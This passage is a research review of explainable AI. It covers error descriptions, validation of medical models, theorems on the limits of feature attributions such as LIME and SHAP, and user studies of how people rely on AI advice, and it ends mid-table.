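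**Worded descriptions.** Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling users in words how an AI performs on particular kinds of case. One of their examples is a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Developers look for kinds of case with many errors, sometimes with software that searches automatically. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are short, cover only common or serious failures, and tell users what to do instead. Telling users what to do instead is easy for the X-ray AI, because a wrong flag means no disease. It is harder when there are many possible answers, because knowing that the AI is wrong doesn't tell the user which answer is right.

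Developers can't always fix the failures they know about. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which engineers said that repairing one fault often caused others, and the extra training data can be expensive. The descriptions leave out undiscovered failures.

Words for probability can also mislead when they're given without numbers. Bhatt and colleagues report that people reading international climate reports took "very likely" to mean about 60%, when it stood for more than 90%. Numbers can confuse people too, and in a survey of Germans and Americans, 20% couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk. Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving rates with the same denominator. For example, "62 in 100 wrong" and "13 in 100 wrong" are easier to compare than "50 of 80" and "20 of 150".

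Software can also find the past images most like the current one and show what happened to those patients. The designers then don't have to define groups in advance, but they must still define "similar". If the software compares only the lungs, most of the ten nearest images may come from fixed scanners, which would make the flag look more reliable than it is.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used real chest X-rays to compare similar cases with LIME and SHAP attributions. They asked how well an ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation could decide whether to do a biopsy. The similar cases were more informative than the attributions. All the explanations were much less informative than the X-rays and other patient data, so similar cases can't replace that data.

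### Error boundaries that people can learn

Users can also learn from experience where an AI fails, if its failures follow a simple enough pattern. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not, and the workers could accept its answer or press a button that computed the right one. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button, so accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

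Each version of the game had 25 workers. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings also generally fell when the objects had more visible features. But when the number of visible features stayed the same, workers did better if a single combination included more features, because the errors were more specific.

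One worker's record shows how hard it can be to learn even a simple rule. Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money, the worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost more on small blue ones. The worker eventually learned to override those too, but accepted a wrong answer on another small red circle before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of the mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

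Bansal and colleagues then added exceptions to the rule:

| Marvin's error rate where the rule applied | Elsewhere | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70%, depending on the version | 0% | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

The last version was harder to learn, but workers had less reason to learn it. Where the rule didn't apply, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, so the results may overstate how easily people learn.

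The X-ray AI resembles the version that workers failed to learn. It is wrong on 62.5% of its portable-scanner flags and on 6.5% of all other images. Unlike the workers, doctors also rarely find out the right answer within seconds, so they would probably need someone to tell them about the scanners. Bansal and colleagues suggest describing error boundaries to users directly, and recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. Researchers have done little to follow this up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

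### Validation before explanation in medicine

Some medical researchers go further and want hospitals to rely on tests of the model instead of explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring medical AI to be explainable and call for rigorous internal and external validation, which they see as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Internal validation compares a model's outputs with outcomes in data like those it learned from, and external validation does the same with patients from elsewhere.

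External validation is a good way to catch misleading test scores. If a model relies on patients' ID numbers or one hospital's use of portable scanners, its accuracy should drop at a hospital where those clues don't predict the outcome. Testers could detect the drop without knowing its cause.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarizes a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, who said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it learned from. General suspicion isn't enough, because in the research Ghassemi presented, medical experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions about as much as advice they thought came from a person. Ghassemi does support using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias, and could agree with Ribeiro and colleagues on this, since their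 best evidence also came from people judging whole models.

Tests of heat maps on X-rays give these doubts some support. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* evaluated seven methods that highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's output. All seven were significantly worse than human experts at locating disease. The methods may not be the only cause, since a correct map of a model that used the wrong part of the image would also miss the disease.

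But validation can replace explanations only where it has been done, and Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation, and even fewer measure uncertainty. A successful test at one site may also not be enough to justify using a model at another. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, calls for repeated validation at each place that uses a model. Repeating the validation also guards against relying on outdated statistics.

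### The costs of reliability information

Someone has to record the true outcomes. If a hospital does further tests only on the patients its AI flags, it will find the 70 false flags but not the 40 patients the AI missed. It could then calculate that 70% of flags are right, but it couldn't calculate that 95% of clearances are right. Recorded outcomes can also be a poor measure of the true ones. Bhatt and colleagues cite an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and severely underestimated how ill Black patients were. If an error table had also treated spending as the true outcome, the algorithm could have looked accurate.

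Finer groups contain fewer cases, so their error rates are less certain. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. These intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

| Evidence | Share with disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 230 flags | 70% | 63% to 75% |
| 80 flags from portable scanners | 37.5% | 28% to 48% |
| Ten similar past cases | 40% | 17% to 69% |

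Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. A doctor who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should reject portable-scanner flags whether the chance of disease is 28%, 48% or anything in between. One who considers a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm should act if the chance is above 33%, which lies inside that range. The best estimate still favours acting, but more data could reverse that. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many flags, or some 4,000 X-rays in all. The problem is worst for rare kinds of patient, and Riley and colleagues warn that a model's own risk estimates are also less certain for these patients.

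Someone must also choose the groups. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, most of which would match none of the hospital's 1,000 patients. Trying many groups produces false discoveries. An analyst who checks 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level should expect about one to seem important by chance. Guo, Ustun and Hullman guard against this by forming groups on one part of the data and testing them on another. Without that check, an analyst could treat every image as its own group and appear to predict every outcome perfectly.

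Testing on new data can't reveal a high error rate in a group that nobody thought to examine. The hospital can count errors by scanner type only if it recorded which scanner was used and someone suspected it mattered.

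## Whether an explanation of the model alone can reveal its errors

An attribution that highlights the scanner mark could raise that suspicion, but it is less clear whether it could also show a doctor that a particular flag is wrong. Researchers have tried to answer this with proofs, and the answer depends on what the doctor already knows.

Chen and colleagues separate three things that a person might understand. The *task boundary*, f, gives the true answer for each case X. The *model boundary*, g, gives the model's output. The third is the error boundary, which they write as

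z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise.

In a review of 32 papers that tested explanations on people, every measure of understanding concerned one of the three. Asking people to guess what the AI will answer tests their knowledge of g, while asking them whether the AI is right tests their knowledge of z.

### Sorting texts in an unknown language

LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from g. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations of this kind:

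- Theorem 1: if people can't see the model's output, the explanation can help them guess it.
- Theorem 2: if people can see the output, the explanation can't help them find the true answer or recognize errors any better than the output alone does, unless they know something about the subject.

Their example is an alien who has to sort human texts by topic without understanding any human language. A program labels one text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the program puts texts with this string of letters under sports, and use that to predict the program's later outputs. But the alien doesn't know what sports are, so the highlighted word doesn't help it tell when the program is wrong.

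The proof uses causal diagrams, but the X-ray example shows the reason more simply. In the hospital with 1,000 X-rays, 30 of the 80 flags on portable-scanner images are right. In a second hospital with the same AI and identical images, 48 of those 80 patients might turn out to be ill. LIME and SHAP would give the same explanations in both hospitals, because neither method uses the outcomes. Rejecting all 80 flags instead of accepting them would reduce a doctor's errors from 50 to 30 in the first hospital but increase them from 32 to 48 in the second. The doctor could not tell from the explanations which hospital they were in. The theorem also covers models that people can read in full, because reading a model reveals all of g but nothing about f.

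Chen and colleagues assume that the output is the best prediction the model can give, so nothing else inside the model would improve it. This assumption can fail when software reduces a score to "flag" or "clear". A doctor who sees "flag" and a full set of SHAP values can recover the score by adding the values to the base value. If the doctor knows that high scores are right more often than scores just above the cut-off, the explanation helps them judge how likely an error is, but only by revealing the score, which the software could have displayed without the explanation.

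Theorem 2 implies that explanations can't produce complementary performance in *discovery* tasks, where people don't already know the right answer, without some assumption about people's "intuitions". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues count any knowledge of the subject as an intuition, from the position of the prostate to the belief that older people reoffend less, and almost everyone who works with an AI has some. Whether an explanation helps doctors therefore depends on what they know and whether that knowledge bears on the AI's errors.

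### Judging a model's reasons

People can check an explanation against their knowledge in two ways. They can assess *relevance*, meaning whether the model used the right kind of information, as when a doctor objects to a model relying on the word "portable" on an X-ray. They can also assess *mechanism*, meaning whether a feature affects the output in a sensible way. Education may be relevant to whether a defendant will reoffend, but a judge should be suspicious if a model predicts re-arrest because the defendant is highly educated.

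Both checks can fail if people's beliefs are mistaken. Chen and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, which most people would call irrelevant. But the fake reviews in the data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street. A reader who dismissed the model's predictions because of "Chicago" would often have rejected correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could instead learn something new from such an explanation, for example that invented reviews are vague about places. But the explanation can't show that this is true, so people would still have to check it against real reviews.

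People can also correctly recognize that a model's reason is bad but mistakenly conclude that its answer is wrong. A scanner mark is not a sign of disease, but an image with one may also show a diseased lung. In the second hospital, a doctor could be right to object to the mark every time and still do worse by rejecting the model's flags than by accepting them.

### Hiding the names of the features

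Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some people couldn't use what they already knew. They asked 242 online participants to guess whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the names.

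There was no real AI. The researchers chose the predictions and highlights themselves, so that some fitted common beliefs about income and others didn't. All the cases were either young people with master's degrees or people in their late forties who had only been to middle school. Among the participants who saw the names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They responded as follows:

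| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| High income for the master's degree, low for middle school | Education | 90.7% |
| High income for the master's degree, low for middle school | Age | 83.6% |
| Low income for the master's degree, high for middle school | Age | 25.0% |
| Low income for the master's degree, high for middle school | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the highlight differs. Agreement fell by seven points when the AI seemed to have used the wrong feature, so people do consider the reasons. But reversing the prediction while keeping the same highlight lowered agreement by 59 to 69 points. Participants mostly accepted predictions they would have made themselves.

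The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show that knowledge helped anyone recognize errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems. The results do suggest that people follow an AI more when they have no basis for judging it, which is sensible if the AI is good.

### An explanation for an ideal reader

Chen and colleagues' alien knows nothing about the subject. Guo, Ustun and Hullman start from the opposite extreme, an *ideal reader* who knows the joint distribution and uses all information perfectly. Their *decision problem* combines the actions *a*, true states *s* and scores u(a, s) that define a task with the joint distribution of the true state and the available information *v*. The ideal reader works out how likely each state is given *v* and takes the action with the highest expected score. Over all cases, the average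 result is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ].

A reader with no information about individual cases must choose the same action for all of them, and the best such choice scores R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The *value of information* is R(V) − R(∅).

In the X-ray example, let a right answer score 1 and a wrong answer 0:

| Information about each image | Best strategy | Average score | Value of information |
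|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always answer "no disease" | 0.80 | 0 |
| AI's output | Follow the AI | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| AI's output and scanner type | Follow the AI except on portable-scanner flags | 0.91 | 0.11 |

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's Proposition 1 concerns a reader who already has the features of the case and the model's output. An explanation computed from these adds nothing:

R(features, output, explanation) = R(features, output).

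The ideal reader could have computed the explanation without help. Decision theorists call such an explanation a *garbling* of the original information, because processing can lose information about the truth but can't add any. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

Suppose an attribution highlights the scanner mark on every flagged image from a portable scanner and does nothing else. An ideal reader who already knows the scanner type stays at 91%. But if the software crops the mark out of the reader's view, the attribution reveals the scanner type and raises the reader from 89% to 91%. This is consistent with the proposition, because the reader lacked a feature. If the attribution highlighted the mark on only a typical half of those images, the reader would reach 90%.

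The proposition shows that any benefit from an explanation must come from something the user lacks or does badly. It doesn't show that explanations are useless to people. By a corollary in the same paper, an ideal reader who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the AI's output either, so if the argument applied to real users, hospitals would have no reason to buy the AI. Error rates and calibrated probabilities wouldn't help the ideal reader either, because that reader already knows the joint distribution they come from. The proposition therefore doesn't favour either kind of information.

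Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways users fall short. Some miss part of what the features reveal, so an attribution might draw a doctor's attention to a patch of lung they had overlooked. Others know the odds but choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry, and may judge an output better by comparing the model's reasons with their own. But a user who doesn't know how either the features or the AI's outputs relate to the truth needs direct information about the truth, such as a calibrated probability.

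Most real users are between the alien and the ideal reader. A doctor knows a lot about lungs but usually doesn't know that 50 of 80 portable-scanner flags are false. An attribution can help the doctor apply what they know about lungs, but it can't provide the number of false flags.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

An explanation can fail because it is bad or because there was little to gain from any explanation. To tell these apart, Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities:

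- The *theoretic value* is how much the ideal reader gains from the features of each case, compared with choosing one action for everybody. It is the same for every explanation, because it sets the most that an explanation could achieve by helping people use the features.
- The *human-complementary value* is how much the ideal reader gains from the features, compared with seeing only the decisions that people made without the explanation. It leaves out information that people already use.
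- The *behavioural value* is how much real people's average score changes when they get the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment, and it can be negative.

In the blog post, Hullman recommends calculating the first two before running the experiment. If the theoretic value is low, the task is a poor test of explanations, because even perfect use of the features would barely improve decisions.

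Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated these values for the biopsy decision in their chest X-ray study, using blood tests as a proxy for whether the patient had heart trouble. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, while skipping it always scored 0.5. The features could raise the ideal reader's score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%. This estimate treats similar cases as identical, so a reader who could use every detail of an image might gain more.

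The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained little information about the blood tests. However, the researchers inferred these decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' reports instead of using doctors' real decisions about biopsies, so the estimate may reflect the rule more than the radiologists. The explanations, including LIME and SHAP, added little to these decisions by themselves. Most of the possible gain would have to come from explanations helping doctors get more information from the images.

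The same researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit may have had another cause, such as greater willingness to follow the AI. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

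An explanation of the model can directly reveal the truth when the question is about the model itself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked which of the two had produced a given text. The explanations described patterns active inside the network. With the three most important patterns, an ideal reader could gain about 96% of the attainable value. This helps an auditor who wants to know how a company trained its model, but it may not directly answer a doctor's question about a patient.

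### How well attributions describe the model

Researchers test whether explanations describe the model correctly, a property called *faithfulness*, far more often than they test explanations on people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from leading machine learning conferences, and found that 56% reported tests of faithfulness and 11% included user studies. By Theorem 2, a faithful explanation isn't enough to reveal errors, but Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanations must still be faithful in most cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree that faithfulness is necessary for improving people's understanding, and the random highlights show that people's scores can rise without it. But a doctor who rejects a model's flag because of the reasons given in an explanation needs those to be the model's real reasons.

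An explanation *can* help people predict a model (Theorem 1), but popular methods may fail even at this. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the model's score minus a baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is *linear* if its attribution for a sum of models is the sum of its attributions for each model.

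Suppose a model scores patients by heart rate alone. Its average score is 0.10, and it gives 0.50 to a patient whose heart beats 120 times a minute. Completeness requires the attribution for heart rate to be 0.40, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is the same whether the model's score peaks at 120 or keeps rising beyond that, so it doesn't show whether a slightly faster heart rate would raise or lower the score.

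The same difficulty affects people who want to know which change would reverse a refusal, or whether a model depends on an irrelevant feature. Rerunning the model on altered cases can answer such questions more directly. In the heart-rate example, scoring the same patient at 125 beats per minute would give the answer.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to every model. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, attributions can reveal how it behaves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much a user must know about the model in advance. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases more than the model's output for this case already does. For a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, SHAP is uninformative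 if the tree could be any size, but informative if the user knows that the tree uses only a few questions for each prediction. Having several explanations doesn't remove the problem.

Günther and colleagues proved this only for data in tables, not for images. Their conclusion gives some support to Rudin's preference for simple models, since attributions can reliably describe only models that are already simple. They also suggest giving users extra information, such as how sharply the model's output can change between similar cases. A user may therefore need to know something about the model as well as the subject before an attribution is useful.

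Correlated features cause another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. If two features contain nearly the same information, one good model may rely on the first and an equally good one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models must either change between them or leave the two features unordered, so it is either unstable or incomplete.

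Theorems like these show what can go wrong but not how often it does. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) provides one measurement, from a readable model whose overall feature importances were known exactly. It compares the true ranking of features with the rankings from SHAP and LIME, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A version of SHAP that works on any model scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used. On this model, SHAP ranked the features well but imperfectly, and LIME ranked them considerably worse.

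### From the model to the world

A perfect description of a model may still be wrong about the world, but many people use attributions to learn about the world. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 59% said one of their goals was to understand patterns in data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers treated explanations of a model as facts about the data, for example by claiming that a feature with a positive SHAP value increases the outcome.

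Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated loan applications. They had written the approval rule themselves, so they knew every feature's true effect. They trained a neural network that predicted approvals with 86% accuracy, then used SHAP to explain its output for an applicant called John. In the true rule, credit score mattered most and being married helped slightly. SHAP ranked John's record of late payments first and gave being married a negative value.

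The first difference isn't really a mistake. For a linear model, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ),

where βⱼ is the feature's effect and xⱼ is the person's value. Late payments lower the chance of approval, so their β is negative. John had none, while the average applicant had about 12, so the bracket is negative too and the product is positive. SHAP correctly shows that John's record helped him compared with the average applicant. Someone who concludes that late payments help people get loans has misread it.

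The formula doesn't explain the negative value for marriage, because John was married and only half of the applicants were. The network may have learned the wrong effect. If so, SHAP could have described the network correctly and still misled a reader about loans.

In 100 further simulated datasets, SHAP values had the same sign as the true effect less than half the time when there were more than 20 features. The formula predicts about half, since roughly half of all people are below average on any feature. Dividing each SHAP value by the person's difference from the average gives a fairer test. In the loan data, this raised the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the features and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6. Some signs were still wrong even when the network was almost perfectly accurate (an AUC of 0.99), because a model can predict accurately using features other than those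 that determine the outcome.

Ragodos and colleagues conclude that explanations should only suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers then test on data. For example, a hospital could treat a highlighted scanner mark as a reason to count errors separately for each type of scanner. Chen and colleagues recommend including the result of such a count in the explanation. In the fake review example, the software could report how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important feature. On a flagged X-ray, the software could highlight the scanner mark and add that only 30 of 80 such flags were right.

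## What people do when shown feature attributions

A highlighted scanner mark might make a doctor doubt the AI's flag. It might also reassure the doctor that the AI had found something, making them more likely to accept the flag whether it is right or wrong. Researchers can tell these effects apart by checking whether people who see attributions reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

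Doctors' overall accuracy can stay the same even when they catch fewer of the AI's errors. The X-ray AI is right on 890 images and wrong on 110. Suppose an overlay led doctors to accept its right outputs one percentage point more often and its wrong outputs eight points more often. They would gain about nine images and lose about nine, so their accuracy would be almost the same. Such a change is easier to overlook when the AI is more accurate.

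### Right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI would have raised their score.

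Bansal, who had also led the assembly-line experiment, and his team therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Some online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, a task the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, of which the AI got 65% right. Each group had about 100 workers. Every group that had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most toward the AI's answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, because no software could produce a reasonable one.

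On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. On beer reviews, workers were right 89% of the time without highlights and 88% with them. But on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly labels a review positive and highlights a cheerful opening sentence. A reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending.

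Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, workers with highlights did about 5% better than those without. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own. Workers learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

The researchers also tried to make people more careful by highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below the median. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so people who became more suspicious also had to work out which seven answers were wrong.

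### A model that people could read in full

Rudin would expect people to do better with a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's whole formula, while the others saw only which features it used. The shortest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

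The short formula helped people guess what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw it followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw a longer model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have made them more accurate.

To test whether people would notice a serious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Anyone who read the model's formula could see why, but in three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who didn't.

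In the experiment where this didn't happen, participants had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. This suggested that people reading the formula were overlooking the odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants therefore saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led to larger corrections, and those who saw the formula no longer differed significantly from those who didn't.

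The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading the same formula, but they had time to look for cases where the model would fail, while participants had to estimate one price after another. Reading a model can therefore help people test it even if it doesn't help them use it on individual cases.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Unlike online workers, who may not know enough to recognize a bad reason, clinicians should be able to recognize a bad medical one. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw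 the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some of the models were deliberately biased.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. The biased models seriously reduced accuracy. Their explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

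This experiment is strong evidence against relying on attributions as a safeguard, because it met the conditions that supporters of attributions ask for: the users knew the subject, the model relied on an irrelevant feature, and the explanation showed it. However, the clinicians had a harder task than the students who caught the wolf classifier, because they had to notice that a highlighted patch of bone was irrelevant and then diagnose the patient without the AI's help.

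Other medical studies don't establish whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain from the heatmap was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct, so explanations that only made people more likely to follow the advice would have produced the same improvement.

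### Placebo explanations

An explanation might change people's behaviour merely by being there. To check for this, some researchers give one group a *placebo explanation*, which looks real but contains no information about the model. The random highlights on hotel reviews were placebos, and they raised accuracy almost as much as real highlights did.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used placebos in a task modelled on LIME's religion experiment. They asked 796 online workers which of two models would better predict the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model had done better in testing on its own city's data but did worse in New York. Workers saw bar charts of feature importance for each model. The bars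 came from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression) or from random numbers.

| Source of the bars | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Workers shown random bars should choose correctly 50% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they reached 60.2% because they also saw each model's error on one listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of ten comparisons with the shorter list of features and six of ten with the longer one, close to what the groups shown random bars scored. With the longer list, SHAP beat random bars by nine points, while ridge regression scored 13 points below them. With the shorter list, no explanation beat random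 bars by more than six points. Attributions can therefore help people choose between models, but researchers can't assume that they will.

Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) tested placebo explanations with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real online purchases, 500 under each condition, and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. One placebo highlighted random features, and the other highlighted useless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

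| What the analysts saw | Seconds per purchase | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and the model's risk score | 51 | 8.9% |
| Also SHAP | 67 | 9.7% |
| Also TreeInterpreter, a similar method | 66 | 10.0% |
| Also LIME | 58 | 11.6% |
| Also random features | 56 | 9.0% |
| Also useless features | 62 | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster. None of the explanations significantly changed the losses, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. The analysts still felt more confident with real explanations than with the score alone.

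An earlier experiment with the same three analysts found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and a small fraud counted as much as a large one. Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both problems and found that the explanations no longer helped.

Their study doesn't show whether explanations helped analysts reject wrong advice, because it doesn't separate cases by whether the model was right. The software also approved or declined the clearest cases automatically, so the analysts mostly saw purchases with middling scores, which gave them little definite advice to reject. The order of the conditions may also matter, because the placebos came last, when the analysts had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted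 features had related to past decisions.

### Heatmaps of things people can recognize

Attributions might work better on pictures, where a heatmap can direct people to something they can inspect. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public photographs that an AI had labeled and asked whether each label was right. Some participants saw photographs from 1,000 everyday categories, and others saw 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label.

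The researchers weighted the results to match the normal mix of easy and hard photographs. On photographs of everyday objects, people with heatmaps scored 6 to 8 points above software that accepted or rejected labels by confidence alone, and people who saw only the confidence scored 4 points above it. On photographs of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the software. Most people can't recognize a rare breed even when a heatmap clearly marks the dog, though they can recognize a cooking pot once a heatmap draws their attention to it.

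One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using any information about the AI being explained. This heatmap helped about as much as the real attributions. Much of the benefit on everyday photographs may therefore have come from pointing out the object rather than from showing how the AI decided.

Even this benefit depended on how often the AI was right. On the full set of test images, two thirds of which the AI had labeled wrongly, people who saw heatmaps were right on 72% to 74% of everyday photographs, compared with 72% for people who saw only the AI's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most kinds of explanation made people accept more labels. Accepting more labels raises accuracy when most are right and lowers it when most are wrong, which could explain why the gain vanished.

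Similar images did better, at 76%. In one case, the AI had labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. With dogs, similar images helped on ordinary photographs but not on ones the researchers had subtly altered to fool the AI. The dogs shown for comparison were often of almost the same breed, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

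### Reading attributions for signs of error

Scores don't show how people reason about an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with help from an AI that was right on ten. They saw LIME attributions for half of the questions. For the rest, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

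Adding the two tasks together gives these results:

| First answer | AI's answer | Right in the end with LIME | Right in the end with similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
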